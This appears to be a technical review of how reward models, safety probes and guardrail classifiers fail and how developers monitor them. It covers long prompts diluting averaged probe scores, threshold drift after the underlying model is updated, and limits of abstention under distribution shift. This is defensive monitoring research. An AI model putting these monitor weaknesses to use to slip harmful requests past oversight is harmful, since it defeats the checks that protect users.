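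Moya and colleagues tested both rules on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Quality depends on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlate positively with quality in training and negatively in testing. In the other task, the safe answer is always preferred, and it usually has more emojis in training but fewer in testing. With 500 ties chosen by $|m|$, the model was right 92.1% of the time in the hotel task, against 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the emoji task, the selected ties gave 68.4% and the random ones 59.3%. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The rule that needs less computation did about as well as the exact one on hotels and better on emojis.

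The edits in these tasks are exact, since a program can swap the details of a hotel or delete emojis without affecting quality. Shortening an explanation is riskier because the edit may remove a useful point. The two answers then aren't equally good, and an accurate model will score them far apart. The low-compute rule favors ties with large margins, so it would tend to select these faulty ones and train the model to ignore the missing point. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

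Edited answers can also expose features that nobody has named. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* calls a preference unstable if the reward model ranks two answers correctly but reverses the ranking after an edit that leaves people's preference the same. In one example, a user says that drinking a lot of alcohol makes them feel better. The reward model first prefers an answer that suggests deep breathing or mindfulness to one that expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. When both answers are reworded without changing their advice, it prefers the second.

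The researchers find the words that the score is most sensitive to and have GPT-4o rephrase them until the reward model's preference flips. This shows that harmless rewording can reverse a preference, but it isn't designed to measure how often ordinary rewording does so.

The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that expands the reward model's internal activations into a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. For each pair of answers, it takes the absolute difference between their features, and a small classifier uses this to predict whether an edit has flipped the preference. According to the paper, flipped pairs differ clearly from other pairs in these features but hardly at all in the original activations.

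The corrections use single answers because a reward model normally scores one answer at a time. One method ranks each feature by how much its average activation rises after the edits, then suppresses those that rise most. If feature $j$ has activation $z_j$ and direction $w_j$, the method adds $(\eta - 1)z_j w_j$ to the reconstructed activations. Setting $\eta = 0$ removes the feature, and a negative $\eta$ reverses it. The other method uses all the features to learn an adjustment for each answer. Neither method retrains the reward model. Suppression applies to every answer, so it can also remove a feature from answers where it is a genuine reason for the score.

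### How much to remove

Most of these experiments can't show how much removing a feature harms a reward model's judgement, because they target features that should never affect that judgement. Nobody should prefer an answer for its opening phrase, and in the hotel test, the building's age has no effect on quality. Length in maths is a similar case. On the five other maths benchmarks, Yang and colleagues also tested two methods designed to remove the influence of length. ODIN, which has separate heads for length and quality, scored 83.2%, and a penalty on differences between the score distributions of short and long answers scored 83.6%, compared with 83.0% for ordinary training. Neither method lowered the score, but the labels depended only on whether the solution was correct. In medical advice or an essay, some of the content that makes an answer longer may be the reason people prefer it.

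The same researchers also measured how much the average reward of correct solutions varied with length. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the penalty. This comparison mixes solutions to different problems, but Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences in reward between answers to the same problem. Some of the variation may therefore come from the problems rather than from length.

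They came closest to measuring what was lost by testing whether the reward still responded to a genuine reason, the correctness of the answer. They replaced only the final answer in correct maths solutions with a wrong one, which should lower the reward. The reward fell in 86.1% of cases for CausalRM, 65.0% for the ordinary model and 29.1% for InfoRM. Changing wrong answers to correct ones gave almost the same percentages. CausalRM evidently became less sensitive to length while still responding to correctness. InfoRM seems to have lost much of that signal, perhaps because its weight on compression was 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's.

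CausalRM's accuracy was stable for adversarial weights from 0.01 to 0.1 but fell at 0.2, which Yang and colleagues attribute to suppressing the preference signal. They measured this on the same seven maths benchmarks they used to report results, and a developer facing a new domain wouldn't have such labels for choosing a weight. Ye and colleagues didn't tune the weights on PRISM's two penalties. They raised both from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first half of training and then lowered them to 0.06. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, PRISM's accuracy was 98.7%, against 99.4% for the ordinary model, but it was higher than that model's in the other three categories. The difference on chat questions is too small to show that the penalties removed something useful.

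Zero correlation between reward and length is a poor target for choosing the strength, as the padding example shows. A developer could instead test the reward model on a few hundred answers and two edited copies of each, one with padding added and one with a useful point deleted. If people judge the padded copy as good as the original and the shortened copy worse, the reward should stay the same for the padded copy and fall for the shortened one. If people dislike the padding, the reward should fall for the padded copy too. The test should also include prompts that ask for a particular length. When a user asks for one sentence, a reward model that ignores length can't detect whether the answer complied.

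## Thresholds, monitoring and abstention after deployment

A judgement model that ignores padding and stock phrases can still make new errors after deployment. Users may send far longer inputs than the training data contained, or the developer may replace the language model whose activations a probe reads. No training method can prepare a model for every such change, so developers also have to monitor the deployed model, adjust its threshold when necessary, and pass some cases to a slower judge.

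### Short training prompts and long inputs

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from halfway through the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of the roughly 3,200 training examples were short prompts, but users may paste in a whole codebase, so the researchers also tested the probes on very long prompts made from code repositories. Some of these contained a harmful request, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

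The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. It missed 14% of the short harmful requests and 99% of the long ones. Averaging explains the failure on long requests. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. With 50 other tokens, the average is 1.5, clearly suspicious. With 900,000 other tokens, it is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

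An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the important ones. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 50 harmful tokens among 900,000 ordinary ones still get only about 5% of the total weight.

Taking the highest token score instead of an average avoids this dilution, but it causes more false alarms on long prompts, because more tokens could score high by accident. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. A threshold that suits short prompts is then far too low for long ones.

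The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. A harmful request can fill a window no matter how long the rest of the prompt is, and a single odd token usually can't raise a window's average much.

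| Classifier | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token score (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Highest window average (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
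| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than changing the probe's design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mostly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

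A better way of combining token scores helped less with conversations in which a user's harmful purpose becomes clear only over several turns. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of these. The training set contained only 41 harmful conversations, so adding more might help. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

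Training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the version that did best on validation data lowered the overall error by a median of 0.3 percentage points across designs. Switching from the simple average to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. Google's AlphaEvolve system automatically searched about 2,500 designs and found a probe about as good as the selected one.

The overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm rate on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a rate of missed harmful requests. This weighting suits a service where harmful requests are rare, but it can hide a complete failure on one kind of input. The simple averaging probe has an overall error of 6.2%, even though it misses nearly every long harmful request.

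Probes are cheap enough to run on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues report that theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify each prompt. They also combined the two in a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. However, the error bars overlap, and the researchers compared cut-offs on the test data, which probably makes the cascade look better than it is.

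### When the underlying model changes

A probe's developer usually sets its threshold once, for example so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts. A later update to the language model may change the activations that the probe scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of keeping the same probe and threshold after such an update.

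They trained linear probes on 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with a later version, using 16 updates to public models of up to nine billion parameters. Two of the updates appear with two datasets, which makes 18 tests. The prompts were the same before and after each update. The table shows five of the tests:

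| Update | False-positive rate after, relative to before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | .40 | .79 | .917 | .911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | .41 | .68 | .920 | .921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | .42 | .57 | .916 | .916 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | .74 | .37 | .978 | .973 |
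| OLMo 2 7B, one later training step | 1.05 | .83 | .84 | .986 | .986 |

For the first update, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) The second Mistral update had the opposite effect, and the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before. AUROC fell by less than .006 in both cases and changed by no more than that in any of the 18 tests.

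AUROC doesn't detect the fault because it is calculated without the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every prompt's score, the same threshold flags 15% of harmless prompts, but AUROC doesn't change because the prompts are still ranked in the same order. A wider spread can also increase false positives. If the standard deviation rises to 1.5 and the mean stays at 0, the threshold flags 6% of harmless prompts.

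Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the scores account for most of the change in false-positive rate that Shire and Kim saw. They rescaled the old scores to the new mean and standard deviation and compared the resulting false-positive rate with the real one. In the second of the study's two phases, the predicted change in the rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved. When they adjusted only the mean, the figures were 73% and 41%.

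How often such failures occur is harder to judge. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first phase. In the second phase, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The first phase mostly compared base models with their chat versions, and the chat versions received raw text without their usual formatting. The missing formatting may explain part of the difference between the phases. The later training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open model, hardly changed the rate.

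Safety training may be particularly disruptive. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves, training on either of two safety datasets moved the probe's false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as training on general instructions did. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They did only one training run per dataset. Some conversations in one safety dataset contained test prompts, but the other dataset contained none and gave similar results.

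### Checking and resetting the threshold

A developer can detect most of these faults by running a stored set of trusted harmless prompts through the updated model, scoring them with the old probe, and counting how many exceed the old threshold. No one has to label anything new, because updating the model doesn't make a harmless prompt harmful.

Shire and Kim's version estimates the change from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the stored prompts' scores before (0) and after (1) the update:

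$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

$T$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the numerator and denominator are estimated false-positive rates. The check raises an alarm if the rate has doubled ($G \geq 2$) or halved ($G \leq 0.5$). In the example with a shift of 1.3, $G$ is about 15.

The study compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. "Damaged" means the real false-positive rate on other harmless prompts had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

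| Check after the update | Damaged cases that raise an alarm | Undamaged cases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by .05 or is below .70 | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate ($G$) | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Any significant change in the distribution of scores | 97% | 54% |

Counting is simpler than estimating and works about as well. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises too many false alarms because scores can change without many prompts crossing the threshold.

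A small stored set makes the threshold less precise. With 1,000 prompts and a target of flagging 1%, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. Even if the true rate is exactly 1%, the number flagged in a new sample of 1,000 will usually fall between about 4 and 16.

If the rate has moved, the developer can set a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts under the updated model. In all nine first-phase tests, this returned the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the first Mistral update, recall was .35 with the new threshold, compared with .40 before the update. The rise to .79 in the table came from flagging more prompts of every kind.

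Stored harmless prompts therefore can't replace a labelled set of harmful ones. If an update lowered only the scores of harmful prompts, the false-positive rate would stay at 1% while recall fell. The stored prompts also need to resemble the harmless traffic that the probe currently scores. Otherwise, the new threshold will be fitted to outdated traffic.

Setting the threshold from live traffic instead of stored prompts is risky when the share of harmful prompts changes. One such method keeps the flagged share of traffic constant across the update. Shire and Kim tested it with harmful prompts making up 1% of traffic before the update and 5% after it. The harmful prompts took up most of the permitted flags and raised the threshold, so recall fell to between .21 and .23 on one of the two datasets.

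Translating the new activations back into the old model's terms preserved AUROC, but with one of the two translation methods the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test. The false-positive rate at the threshold therefore still needs checking after a repair that preserves AUROC.

### Abstaining from some verdicts

A selective predictor is a classifier that decides a case only when a confidence score is above a cut-off, and passes the other cases to a person or a more expensive model. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides. Precision here means the share of those decisions that are correct, whether the verdict was "acceptable" or not.

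Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how many labels it takes to certify a selective predictor's precision. Suppose the target is 90%, so at most 10% of its decisions may be wrong. The developer labels $n$ cases on which it would act and counts the errors, $E$. The predictor passes if so few errors would be unlikely at an error rate of 10%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{E} \binom{n}{i} (.10)^i (.90)^{n-i} \;\leq\; .05$$

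If the predictor makes no errors, 29 labelled cases are enough, and if it makes one, 46 are needed. A predictor that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing, provided the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the cases it will judge.

A good predictor can also fail by chance, so developers need more labels than these minimum numbers. A predictor with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 communities, takes 450 cases per group, because the 5% risk of a wrong certificate applies to all 50 together. If the true error rate is 9%, that rises to 13,407 per group. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from lowering the error rate than from collecting more labels.

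Requiring a separate certificate for each group reduced coverage in Priye and colleagues' moderation test, which had no distribution shift. They used comments from the Civil Comments dataset and a simple classifier with 89% accuracy. With a target of 90%, the classifier could act on 97% of comments when it needed a single certificate, and on 85% when each of five groups needed its own.

### What abstention can do under shift

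A certificate applies only to the distribution that the labelled cases came from. Priye and colleagues tested two kinds of shift using intent classification, in which a model identifies what a user wants from an assistant, such as checking a balance or booking a table. The same statistical problems arise in judgements of conduct, but the figures may not carry over because intent classification is not a moral judgement.

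One test changed the share of requests that matched none of the model's intents. When these requests made up 30% of traffic, the old cut-off gave a precision of .753. Reweighting the labelled cases to the true new class shares and then choosing the cut-off again raised precision to .935, but coverage was only .455. With estimated shares, the predictor acted more often, with coverage of .687, but its precision of .867 missed the 90% target.

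Reweighting also uses up labelled data, because Priye and colleagues correct the proportions by discarding cases at random. Suppose 6.25% of 1,000 labelled requests match no intent, and the developer needs a sample in which 30% match none. The developer can keep all 62 or so unmatched requests but only about 146 of the others, which leaves about 208 cases for the new certificate.

In the other test the inputs stayed the same, but some of the model's confident correct answers became wrong. This is concept shift, so reweighting can't help. When 5% of those answers became wrong, choosing a new cut-off with fresh labels gave a precision of .913 at a coverage of .517. At 10%, the predictor abstained on every case. The model was still confident about the cases that had become wrong, so raising the cut-off couldn't separate them from the others. The developer then has to retrain the model on the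 new verdicts, or change the written policy if the classifier reads one.

Monitoring was too slow to prevent much harm. Priye and colleagues' monitor obtained labels for 5% of traffic. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers became wrong, it detected the change within 2,000 "probes" (apparently monitored requests) only 11.3% of the time. At that sampling rate, 2,000 requests yield 100 labels. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, the expected number of errors among those labels rises from 5 to 7.5, a difference that random variation can easily hide. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 540 labels, or nearly 11,000 requests, for an 80% chance of detecting such a rise. A monitor must test repeatedly, which requires even more labels.

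A developer who knows about a rule change shouldn't wait for a monitor to detect it. Relabelling a few hundred cases on the day the rules change is much faster than waiting for errors on such cases to accumulate in a random sample.

### Predicting a guardrail's mistakes

Privacy rules may prevent people from reading any production traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes using a second model to predict whether a guardrail, a safety classifier that screens prompts or answers, has decided correctly. The second model is trained on labelled public data and receives the text and the guardrail's decision, but not the guardrail's internals.

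Faulkner and colleagues used 13 safety and security datasets, and repeatedly trained on 12 and tested on the thirteenth. They compared GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labelled examples, with a small neural network that reads text embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) and with fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often the second model was right about the guardrail's decisions, using the best version of the prompted and fine-tuned methods:

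| Guardrail | Guardrail's own accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Embedding network | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% | 70.3% | 76.2% |

The right baseline is the guardrail's own accuracy, since that is the result of always trusting it. Against that baseline, GPT-5.4 gained about 26 points for the weakest guardrail, but 11 and 14 for the other two.

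Some of this decline is arithmetic. Let $e$ be the guardrail's error rate, $R$ the share of its errors that the second model recognises, and $F$ the share of its correct decisions that the second model wrongly doubts. The gain over always trusting the guardrail is

$$eR - (1-e)F$$

As a guardrail improves, the second model that checks it has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions it could wrongly flag. Suppose the second model flags 70% of errors ($R = .70$) and 10% of correct decisions ($F = .10$). Its gain over accepting every guardrail decision is 24 points when the guardrail's error rate is 42%, 15 points at 31%, and −2 points at 10%. Below an error rate of 12.5%, using the second model would be worse than accepting every decision.

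The stronger guardrails' errors also seem harder to recognise. The most accurate GPT-5.4 version for each guardrail found 72% of Granite Guardian's errors but only 61% to 62% of the others'. Three guardrails, two of them almost equally accurate, are too few to establish how quickly the benefit declines.

Part of the gain may reflect GPT-5.4's greater ability. The guardrail gives yes-or-no verdicts, so reversing every verdict that GPT-5.4 classifies as wrong would produce a classifier as accurate as GPT-5.4's predictions in the table. A developer who can afford to run such a model on all traffic could consider using it as the guardrail.

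The fine-tuned and embedding models are more useful for choosing which decisions to review. They estimate the probability that each decision is correct, and even the best estimates were off by about 20 percentage points on average. They still ranked decisions fairly well, with AUROCs of .73 to .78 for the best fine-tuned model. By accepting the decisions with the highest confidence first, the best method for each guardrail could accept 38% to 52% of decisions at an error rate of 15%, compared with error rates of 33% to 44% if every decision were accepted.

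Faulkner and colleagues found those error rates using the test labels. Without any labels from the new domain, a developer would have a useful ranking but wouldn't know where to put the cut-off.

### Choosing which cases to label

A random sample of recent traffic contains mostly easy cases, and few violations if violations are rare. For toxicity moderation, *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes monitoring changes in the overall text, in particular kinds of harm, and in signs of model error such as uncertain cases and likely misses. When the monitors indicate a relevant shift, it retrains the classifier on difficult cases chosen according to what has gone wrong, instead of a random sample. The reasoning is that a new coded insult may spread quickly without noticeably changing the average comment.

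However, a developer who labels only the cases where the model is uncertain can miss new errors. In Priye and colleagues' test of concept shift, the new errors were among the cases where the model was most confident. The selected cases are also harder than normal traffic, so they can't show the overall error rate.

A developer who can have some traffic labelled could therefore proceed as follows:

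1. After every model update, score the stored harmless prompts and the labelled harmful ones again. If only the false-positive rate has moved, reset the threshold before paying for new labels.
2. Label a random sample from each setting, including cases that the model didn't flag. With 300 verdicts, an estimated error rate of 5% is accurate to within about 2.5 points.
3. Label extra cases where errors seem likely. These include scores near the threshold, disagreements between the classifier and a stronger model, inputs unlike the training data in length or vocabulary, and groups whose flag rate has suddenly changed.
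4. Relabel some old cases under the current rules. If annotators follow the same procedure as before but give different verdicts on the same texts, the norm has probably changed, which new texts alone can't show.
5. Show annotators the surrounding conversation and ask for the verdict that the model must give, not for a description.
6. Record how likely each case was to enter the sample, and correct for it when estimating error rates.

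The correction in the last step can be large. Suppose 500 of 10,000 unflagged messages have scores just below the threshold. The developer labels 100 of these and finds 30 violations, then labels 100 of the other 9,500 and finds one. The raw share of violations in the labelled sample is 31 in 200, or 15.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 150 + 95 = 245 missed violations, or about 2.5% of unflagged messages. Most of the uncertainty comes from the single violation in the larger group, since finding a second one there would have added another 95 to the estimate. If the total matters, the next labels should go to that group.

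When repairing the model, the developer should keep part of the random sample out of training. The developer can choose a new threshold on one half of the sample and test it on the other. If the errors largely disappear, the model's ranking of cases was sound and the model can stay as it is. If violations still score below many acceptable cases, the developer needs to retrain on the labelled cases, including the difficult ones, and then set the threshold again, because the new model's scores won't be on the same scale as the old model's.
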